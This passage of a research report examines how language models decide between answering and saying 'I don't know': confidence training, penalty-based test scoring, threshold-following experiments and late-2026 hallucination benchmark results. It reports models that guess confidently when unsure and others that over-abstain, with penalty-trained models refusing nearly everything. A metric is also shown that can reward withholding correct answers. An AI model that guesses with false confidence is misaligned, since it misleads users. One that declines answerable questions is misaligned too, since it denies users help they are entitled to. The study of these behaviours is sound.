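| Binary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
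| Confidence training | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Confidence training lowered accuracy by less than one point and nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training. But token probability had a higher AUROC on those questions, so it would be slightly better for choosing which answers to withhold. The token probabilities were far too high because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning and then repeats it with near certainty.

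The trained confidence was more useful on the six other tests, where it separated right from wrong answers better than any alternative. But a calibration error of 0.21 is large enough that someone who withheld every answer below 75% confidence couldn't rely on the rest being right at least 75% of the time.

Confidence training did less well on math, where its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate classifier. It caught up when Damani and colleagues first had the model imitate examples of reasoning about uncertainty, but the model's accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence training could supply the scores for their filter, but they didn't test it, so there is no comparison of the two approaches at equal answer rates.

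Che and colleagues trained models to report confidence on the same difficult question mix that had made their penalty-trained models refuse almost everything. They gave correctness a weight of 2 and applied the 82% answering threshold only after training. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of easy questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% of easy questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy.

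Reporting confidence also prevented the collapse in the simulation with an error penalty of 4.5. The model that reported its confidence answered 44% of the questions, close to the ideal 47%, and earned 97% of the best possible score.

In the runs with real language models, however, the confidence came from a simple probe of the model's internal state after it had read the question. Che and colleagues did not test whether the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

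### What a stated confidence measures

Stated confidence is often the only measure of confidence that outsiders can get from a commercial model. Kumaran (2026) asks whether it measures the chance of being right at all in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. He had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, without mentioning abstention to them. He then showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

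Stated confidence predicted this later decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average, and the gap was similar in ordinary and reasoning models. Token probabilities predicted the decision about as well as they predicted correctness.

This pattern could arise even if confidence is only an imprecise estimate of correctness, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence is low will have confidence that predicts abstention almost perfectly. To test this explanation, Kumaran took the four ordinary models and removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. In these models, stated confidence therefore partly reflects a willingness to stand by the answer that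 has little to do with whether the answer is right.

Kumaran also found this willingness in the activations of Gemma 4 31B. Just after the model had answered, and before it had been told that it could abstain, a probe of its activations predicted whether it would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

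The finding is a problem for developers who filter answers by stated confidence and for those who ask a model to abstain when unsure, because both methods may rely on the same imperfect signal. For ordinary models, token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. For reasoning models, stated confidence was better in four of the seven cases that Kumaran could compare, probably because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of thought rather than concentrated in the final answer. Kumaran suggests training that ties confidence more closely to correctness, as Damani and colleagues' reward does, but he did not test a model trained that way.

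## Would changing how tests are scored reduce guessing?

On a multiple-choice exam that counts only right answers, a student loses nothing by guessing, so some examiners began subtracting points for wrong answers long before language models existed. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the penalty in each question. With this scoring, a simple method for reducing hallucinations raised a model's score in their experiment instead of lowering it. But models told the penalty still answer too often when it is high. A better test also changes how models behave in ordinary conversations only if developers train them to do well on it.

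### Penalties in human exams

Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the usual rule. If each question has C options,

score = right − wrong/(C − 1)

and a blank costs nothing. A student with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test therefore scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. The error penalty L is 1/(C − 1), which makes the answering threshold 1/C, exactly the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out even one option should still guess. In one of Frary's examples, a student rules out one of four options on each of 15 questions and guesses among the rest. On average that gives 5 right and 10 wrong, a gain of 1⅔ points.

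This penalty is far too mild to prevent most hallucinations. A birthday has 365 possible dates, so the formula would set the penalty at 1/364. A model that knew only the month would still gain by guessing the day, even though it would be wrong about 29 times in 30. To discourage guesses like that, a tester has to base the penalty on the harm a wrong answer does, not on the number of possible answers.

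Penalties change how people answer test questions. *The Effect of Instructions on Multiple-Choice Test Scores* reports an experiment in which about 240 people were randomly assigned to one of four combinations of instructions and scoring that discouraged guessing to different degrees. With stronger discouragement, people generally skipped more questions and gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The researchers also expected scores to become more reliable, but they didn't.

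Other research has found little benefit for measurement either. Frary summarized the research as showing that the benefits and harms of penalties were usually minimal. Under a model described by the Paris School of Economics, scoring with and without penalties also measures ability with similar error. Lord (1974) had earlier argued for penalties in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. He rejected the assumption that examinees either know an answer or guess at random, and argued that penalties were clearly superior under a different assumption, which he wanted researchers to test.

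The main harm is to cautious students. Some wrongly believe that blind guessing will lower their score on average, and others are timid. When examinees go back and answer questions they had left blank, they get more right than chance would predict, so two students with the same knowledge can get different scores because one is more willing to guess. A field experiment in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* found that how many questions people left blank depended on gender and other characteristics as well as knowledge.

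These are strong reasons to count only right answers. The GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions, did so by 1984, and the SAT has done so since 2016. Even without a penalty for wrong answers, only 44% of GRE examinees answered every question in 1984.

The case against penalties for wrong answers is weaker for language models. An examiner wants to measure what students know, so differences in how cautious students are distort the scores. Someone testing a language model also wants to measure whether it abstains when it should.

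### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric if it includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. Moon (2026) reproduces their wording in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. For a threshold of 75%, the question ends with "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and a statement that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. For ordinary accuracy, where the threshold is zero, the instruction is "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

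Credit for abstaining gives a model the same incentive as a penalty for errors. With an error penalty of 3, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. Dividing each score by 4 and adding 0.75 turns these into 1, 0.75 and 0, so abstaining now earns credit. For any error penalty L, the conversion is to divide by 1 + L and add the threshold t. This preserves the order of the average scores, so the best decision stays the same. The conversion is easy to get wrong. Moon points out that the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues paired the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

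The two versions are equivalent for a test-taker who cares only about the average score. But people often care about more than the average, and *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* attributes the differences in its field experiment to risk aversion. Language models can also respond differently to rules that are mathematically the same.

### An experiment with four commercial models

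Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They wanted to see whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and checks whether the answers agree. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know".

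When the questions said nothing about scoring, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models:

| | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, abstaining on disagreement | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 8% |

The method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, however, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. That score is accuracy minus the wrong-answer rate, so wrong answers must have fallen from 44% to 14% of all questions. GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for each correct one it lost, and the method improves its score at any penalty above about 0.23. Its answer rate fell from 93% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 47%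 to 25%.

A penalty can therefore reward the method even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty makes the test fairer because it tells the model how cautious to be. It also lets testers measure accuracy and caution separately by asking the same questions at several penalties.

When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring, the method helped at all four penalties they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). The gain at zero can't have come from abstaining, since withholding an answer never raises accuracy, so it must have come from using the extra computation to give better answers. That computation raises a developer's costs, because producing two answers and comparing them takes three calls to the model instead of one.

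At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, although it was instructed to answer only if it was at least 75% likely to be right. Moon notes that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to make answering worthwhile.

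### Do models follow the threshold?

A model can fail this test because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare that chance with the threshold. Better calibration would fix only the overestimation.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 frontier models barely responded to a stated penalty for wrong answers. The questions covered school math, medical exams and graduate-level science, and the penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong scores 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1, but −9.1 at a penalty of 100. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA responded more, perhaps because its questions are about obscure facts, which a model can more easily recognize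 as unfamiliar.

Other studies fall between these results. According to Moon's summary, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but still didn't always make the choices that would maximize their score. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that abstention hardly changed with the penalty.

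Some models are too cautious. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B at different thresholds and found that the model gave too little weight to its own confidence. One extra percentage point of confidence offset only about two thirds of a point on the threshold. Moon reports that, in the same research, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

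Moon tested the two parts of the problem separately in small open models. The main group was 12 checkpoints of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon gave them 500 trivia questions with the rule that Kalai and colleagues had used, then repeated the test with an added line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". These are the shares of questions on which they abstained:

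| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small checkpoints, original wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 small checkpoints, added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, original wording | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, added line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

The wording of the instruction had a large effect on how often the models abstained, while changing the threshold had almost none. Comparing only "no threshold" with "75%" would have made the models seem to follow the rule. At a 75% threshold, the models abstained 24% of the time when the rule was restated as a 3-point penalty, and 35% and 10% of the time under two other paraphrases. They abstained 55% of the time when invited to say "I don't know" with no mention of a threshold.

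Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model whose confidence stays the same should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. With the original wording, the checkpoints did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did it on 40%. Changing the threshold could also have changed a model's confidence, so some of these reversals may not mean that the model misapplied the threshold.

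Moon then removed the need to estimate confidence by showing each model its earlier answer, stating the probability that the answer was correct, and asking whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored much higher, at 0.46, but the table shows that it barely adjusted its abstention when it had to judge its own answers. Better confidence estimates alone would therefore probably not solve the problem for the small models. The four commercial models might be different, since Moon tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

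### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

If instructions aren't enough, a developer can put the threshold in the training prompts and change the reward to match. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B on math problems. For each problem they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t).

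The model did not learn to follow the threshold. Its abstention rate hardly depended on t, and it declined too many problems even at t = 0, where it should have answered everything. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that changing thresholds add to training. The choice of thresholds may also have contributed. A model that ignores t faces the average penalty, and the average of t/(1 − t) over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is infinite because the penalty grows so quickly as t approaches 1. Training would therefore push such a model strongly towards abstaining.

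Mohamadi and colleagues used only finite penalties and still had limited success. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition math with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for wrong answers, using either a separate model for each penalty or one shared model that was given the penalty in its prompt. Among the separate models, abstention rose with the penalty from almost zero to 34%, and wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%. The shared model also abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points. A model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than the shared model, which suggests that the shared model had mostly learned to act as if the penalty were always average.

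The separate models also lost accuracy as they became more cautious. Training with a penalty of 1 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, to 87.6%, and cut wrong answers by about five points, to 6.25%. With a penalty of 10, accuracy was only about 63%.

Moon tried supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. After training on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of the test questions at 50% but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered more questions as the threshold fell, as it should, with 5% answered at 75%, 27% at 50% and 64% at 30%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. Training on two thresholds worked better in Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at the unseen 75% threshold,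 although Moon trained that model only once.

Wu and colleagues had more success when they took the threshold out of the prompt and trained the model to state a confidence p, which the system compares with the threshold afterwards. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, then averaged over all thresholds. A threshold up to p gives the reward for answering, and a higher one gives the reward for abstaining. The average comes to

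reward = 2p × (1 if right, otherwise 0) − p²

Damani and colleagues obtained the same reward by adding a point for correctness to the Brier score. This reward therefore trains the model for every threshold at once, without requiring the prompt to state any of them.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, the resulting model got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% for a version trained only for accuracy. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.90 instead of 0.79. Some of this improvement carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, though the model still got only about 6% of the questions right. Adjusting the cut-off outside the model is so far the more dependable way to apply a user's threshold.

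### From better tests to fewer guesses

People rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be. A model could learn to abstain when a question includes a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't, so a good open-rubric score is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Testers therefore also need to ask questions with no stated rule and score the answers with a penalty that suits the subject. Pan and colleagues designed their training method partly to avoid asking users for a risk level. A developer can instead put the risk level in the system prompt, but this helps only if the model follows thresholds.

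Grading each response as correct, wrong or abstained also gives no credit for useful warnings. "Probably 1972, but I'm not sure" and "1972" get the same score, even though a user who reads the hedged answer knows to check the date. Training a model to do well on such a test therefore doesn't reward hedging.

The line between answering and abstaining can also be unclear. With the original wording, Moon's main grader, a language model, counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those didn't abstain in their first sentence. A simpler grader that checked only the first sentence would have counted them as answers. Disagreements between graders matter more as the penalty for wrong answers rises. At a penalty of 9, reclassifying one abstention as a wrong answer cancels the points from nine correct answers.

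Even a well-designed score affects models only if developers act on it. They may care more about accuracy, or about the confident answers that people tend to prefer. They can't simply copy a test's penalty for wrong answers into the training reward, because a high penalty can teach a model to refuse almost everything.

Some leaderboards have begun to discourage guessing, but others still encourage it. AA-Omniscience, launched in 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. In its version of SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI tells the model that errors carry no penalty, an open rubric that encourages guessing. The tests by Moon and by Mohamadi and colleagues penalize errors, but they are research studies, not rankings on which developers compete.

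OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, two days after *Nature* published the article by Kalai and colleagues. According to the blog Live in the Future, the model had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten instead of abstaining. Although the article came too late to influence the model, the preprint had been public for seven months and most of the researchers behind it had worked at OpenAI, so knowing about the incentive was evidently not enough to stop the guessing.

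## How often do current models guess, and what do they give up to guess less?

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a hallucination rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a user also needs the model's accuracy to estimate how many false answers to expect. Accuracy also gives an idea of what a model gives up by being cautious. Argon makes very few errors, but it answers only about half of the questions.

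### What the test asks and how it scores

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. For the first version, Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent, running on GPT-5, to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and are meant to be answerable only by experts. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. A response counts as an abstention if it states that the model can't be certain without checking a source, or if it states that the model doesn't know and then offers two possible names.

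The models have no search tool or documents, and they are prompted to give just the answer. They guess despite also being told to say so if they don't know ("it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer").

The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per hundred questions, which amounts to an error penalty of 1. Artificial Analysis (2025) defends a penalty for factual questions but not for tasks such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. By December 2026, the highest score was 67.

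The hallucination rate uses a smaller denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

A model's hallucination rate can be far from the share of its answers that are false, as two Claude models show. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lowest in the first results. It therefore gave wrong answers to 26% of the other 84%, or 22% of all questions. Leaving out partially correct answers, it was wrong 58% of the time when it answered. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model in December 2026, has a hallucination rate of about 57%, but only about 13% of its answers are wrong, because it gets so many questions right that few are left for it to guess on.

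*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the specialist publisher DeepLearning.AI, wrongly defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, but if 88% of the model's answers had been wrong, it could have answered at most 12% of the questions correctly.

A model doesn't need to know much to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the December 2026 leaderboard, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

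### The late-2026 results

The index, the accuracy and the hallucination rate are linked, so any two of them give the third:

wrong-answer rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

index = accuracy − wrong-answer rate

Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has an index of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so its accuracy must be about 65%. The table uses the same calculation for five models on version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026. Artificial Analysis reports Astra's rate in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the scores for Opus, Carbon and Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and Fable's scores on its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

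| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Answer rate | Risk (wrong ÷ answered) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 57% | 79% | 12% | 91% | 13% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 65–77% | 14–21% | 86–91% | 15–24% | 45–63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% | 54 |
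| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Astra's figures are ranges because Artificial Analysis says only that Astra ranks second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Its accuracy is therefore above Opus 5.5's 65% and at most 77%, the lowest of the three Fable scores that lead the leaderboard.

The answer rates are probably a few points too low for every model because they leave out partially correct answers. In the first results, Claude 4.5 Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to 38% of the questions. The lowest attempt rate of any model, almost certainly Haiku's, was 42%, which leaves about 4% for partially correct answers.

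Compared with Carbon, Opus 5.5 answers 20 more questions per hundred, getting about 7 more right and 13 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point, Opus scores higher only when a wrong answer costs less than about 0.6 points. Fable 5.2 is a different case. It gets 21 more right than Carbon and only about 7 more wrong, so it scores higher unless the penalty is close to 3 or above, even though its hallucination rate is five times as high. Here are the scores per hundred questions at three penalties:

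| Error penalty | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −29 | −91 | 17 | 29 |

With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable and the two Gemini models are nearly tied. With a penalty of 9, Argon scores highest of the four because it guesses less. Artificial Analysis ranks models with a penalty of 1, which suits users for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

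The company also includes the test in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, but there it scores accuracy and the hallucination rate separately and gives accuracy twice the weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This can reward a very accurate model for withholding a right answer. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and the other 9 are abstentions or partially correct. If it declined to answer one of those 79 questions, its accuracy would fall by one point, but its hallucination rate would fall from 12/21 to 12/22, or by 2.6 points, because the extra abstention enlarges the denominator. At half the weight, that drop is worth 1.3 points of accuracy, so the model's combined score would rise slightly.

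### Did the models learn more or decline more?

When the wrong-answer rate falls from one release to the next, the model must have answered fewer questions, got more of them right, or both. These are six steps for which the published scores allow the calculation, again leaving out partially correct answers:

| Step | Right | Wrong | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 4 Argon | 54% → 50% | 41% → 8% | 95% → 58% |
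| Gemini 4 Argon → Gemini 4 Carbon | 48% → 58% | 2% → 5% | 50% → 63% |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% → 59% | 49% → 38% | 88% → 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 59% → 63% | 38% → 19% | 97% → 82% |
| GPT-6 Sol → GPT-6.1 Sol | 54% → 62% | 27% → 20% | 82% → 83% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus → Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% → 65% | 31% → 17% | 67% → 83% |

The second row uses version 1.1 of the test, the last row compares version 1 with version 1.1, and the others use version 1. Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy and corrects faulty ones. The change makes little difference for most models. Artificial Analysis found that the index was 2 points lower on average on the new version.

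Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro led the index when it came out in November 2025, mainly because of its accuracy (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). It answered nearly every question. Ten months later, Google's Argon answered 37 fewer questions per hundred, with 4 fewer right answers and 33 fewer wrong ones. Withholding 37 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers at random would have removed about 21 right ones, so Argon is either much better at choosing what to withhold or knows more than Gemini 3 Pro did.

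If Argon contains more knowledge, the 4-point loss understates the effect of its abstentions, because the fair comparison would be with a version of Argon that answers every question. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a slightly larger drop, 5 points, relative to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the release in between.

Carbon, which came out four weeks after Argon, partly reversed Argon's shift toward abstention. It answered about 13 more questions per hundred, getting 10 more right and 2 or 3 more wrong. Its hallucination rate was 11%, nearly triple Argon's 4%, but it scores higher than Argon as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about four times the credit for a right one. Carbon may know more, or Google may have made it more willing to answer. To the extent that Google made it more willing, Argon had been declining questions it would have answered correctly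 about four times in five, which is over-abstention at any penalty below that threshold.

Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on November 18, 2026. It doesn't have one of the three lowest hallucination rates on the December leaderboard, so its rate is presumably at least 8%.

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's models gave fewer wrong answers only because they gave more right ones. They also declined to answer less often. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 57%, but its hallucination rate was nearly 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate was 92%.

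GPT-6 Astra broke this pattern in September 2026, with a hallucination rate of 51%. Artificial Analysis (2026) points out that, unlike some models, it lowered this rate without losing accuracy. Of the 19-point fall in wrong answers, about 15 points came from declining more questions and 4 from getting more right. (When gpt-5-thinking replaced o3, the small fall in wrong answers on SimpleQA also came mostly from abstention.) Abstaining may still have lowered Astra's accuracy. It declined up to 18% of the questions, and if it would have guessed one in ten of those correctly, answering them would have raised its accuracy by almost 2 points.

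GPT-6.1 Sol came out one week after GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that accuracy rose by 8 points and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. The answer rate hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from correct answers replacing wrong ones. Wrong answers fell by about a quarter, much more than the change in the hallucination rate suggests.

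GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more again, with a hallucination rate of 59% on version 1.1, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra. It answered at least 86% of the questions. GPT-6 Astra can have answered at most about 83%, because its index was no higher than Opus 5.5's leading score of 48. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra also gave more wrong answers depends on its accuracy. If accuracy rose from 63% to 75%, for instance, wrong answers would have fallen from 18.5% to about 15% of all questions despite the higher hallucination rate.

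The hallucination rate of Anthropic's Opus models barely changed in a year, from 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus, as implied by the paper's scores, to 50% for Opus 5.5. Over the same period, the wrong-answer rate fell from 31% to 17%. This improvement came entirely from knowledge, since Opus 5.5 answered about 16 more questions per hundred than Claude 4.1 Opus and got 29 more right. The index rose from 5 for Claude 4.1 Opus to 10 for Opus 4.5, 26 for Opus 4.7 (as listed by the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko) and 48 for Opus 5.5.

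### What the scores leave open

Changing a model's reasoning effort, which users can set, may affect how often it guesses as much as a new release does. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium, about the same as Argon's at high effort. Longer reasoning made several models answer more often on SimpleQA, and it may have done the same for Carbon. Effort made little difference for Fable 5.2. Going from high to maximum raised its accuracy from 77% to 79% and its index from 64 to 67, so its wrong-answer rate changed by only about one point. Someone comparing one model at medium effort with another at maximum could therefore mistake a difference in settings for a difference in training.

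Argon's own rate is also uncertain. It was 15% on the first version of the test, in September, and 4% on version 1.1 a month later. Its index rose by 4 points while the average model's fell by 2. One possible reason is that Artificial Analysis corrected faulty questions. A model that answers only when it is confident makes few real errors, so faulty reference answers could account for much of its wrong-answer rate. But removing them should have helped GPT-6 Astra noticeably too, and its rate only fell from 51% to 50%. Google may also have changed Argon, which was still available only to selected users.

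Other leaderboard entries need checking too. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, which contradicts the 49% that follows from the paper and is probably a data error. Random variation is a smaller problem. Artificial Analysis runs the 3,000 questions once per model, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 2 points. The gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5 is much larger than that, but the gap between 50% and 51% could be due to chance.

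All of these models answered the same prompt without search, which makes the comparison fair but limits the results to that situation. A chatbot with web access can look up the heating value of coke, and browsing raised o3's accuracy on PersonQA to almost 97%. The prompt also asks for a bare answer, so a model can't add a useful warning such as "probably 24.8, but check". The questions are deliberately hard, so Astra's 59% rate doesn't mean it guesses that often in ordinary conversations.

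Overall scores can also hide differences between subjects. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Artificial Analysis uses other tests for longer work. Its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination or misses any required point, so a model can't do well just by leaving out whatever it is unsure of.

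Readers of system cards can also confuse over-refusal with unnecessary abstention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". This refers to requests that a model might wrongly treat as harmful, so it doesn't measure how often the model says "I don't know" to a question it could have answered.

The largest gap in the evidence is how Google and OpenAI made their models more cautious. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists Gemini 3 Pro's size, architecture details and training methods as undisclosed. The same scores could come from rewarding the model for abstaining, filtering out low-confidence answers, or improving its ability to predict which questions it can answer correctly.

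Outsiders could still measure how many correct answers Argon loses by abstaining if they repeated the test with an instruction to guess. The same change to the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA by 5.8 points. A rise in Argon's accuracy from 48% to 50% would mean that abstaining loses few correct answers, while a rise to 60% would mean that it loses a fifth of the correct answers Argon could give.

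## When is "I don't know" worse for the user than a likely answer?

Google's Gemini 4 Argon declines to answer about half of the questions on AA-Omniscience. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would have been more useful than none to some people, but dangerous to others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published guidance on how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

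That ranking isn't enough to decide whether to answer. A model has to choose before it knows whether its answer is right, so the decision depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, which the ranking doesn't quantify. OpenAI says a model should express more doubt when it is less certain and when a wrong answer could do more harm. Its rule of thumb is to mention doubt whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does.

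### A trivia question and a drug dose

The points scheme behind the answering threshold gives every abstention a score of zero. In practice, a user who gets no answer does something else instead, and a user who gets a wrong answer sometimes notices. Let a right answer be worth 1. Let H be the average loss from a wrong answer, counting errors that the user catches in time as harmless, and let v be the value of what the user would do without an answer. Answering is then better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above

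(H + v)/(1 + H)

When v is zero, this is the ordinary threshold. Here are four situations with invented values:

| Situation | H | v | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of a song, user would drop the question | 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| Year of a song, user would look it up | 0.25 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Child's dose of a medicine, user would call a pharmacist | 40 | 0.9 | 99.8% |
| Child's dose of a medicine, user would guess | 40 | −19.5 | 50% |

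Believing the wrong year for a song does little harm, so an answer that is fairly unlikely to be right is still worth giving to someone who would otherwise drop the question. If the user would otherwise look the year up, the model has to be more reliable to be worth asking.

The threshold for the dose question is very high or moderate, depending on what the parent would do without an answer. A parent who can call a pharmacist loses very little when the model abstains, so the threshold is very high. The parent in the last row has nobody to ask and would guess, with a 50% chance of being right. That guess is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 40, or −19.5, and the threshold equals the parent's own chance of guessing correctly. This threshold is the same for any H, because someone who will act on a guess anyway is better off with a better guess, however dangerous an error would be. This assumes that the parent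 would give the medicine regardless. If the parent would give it only because of the model's answer, the very high threshold applies.

A chatbot usually can't tell these two parents apart, since they may type the same question. But it can make "I don't know" more useful by saying where to find the answer. When a model can't compute a string's hash (a kind of digital fingerprint), OpenAI wants it to recommend a tool that can. A participant in *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of a curated AI assistant for policy and development research, also wanted the assistant to redirect them, as an honest person would.

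### How people use an answer that comes with doubt

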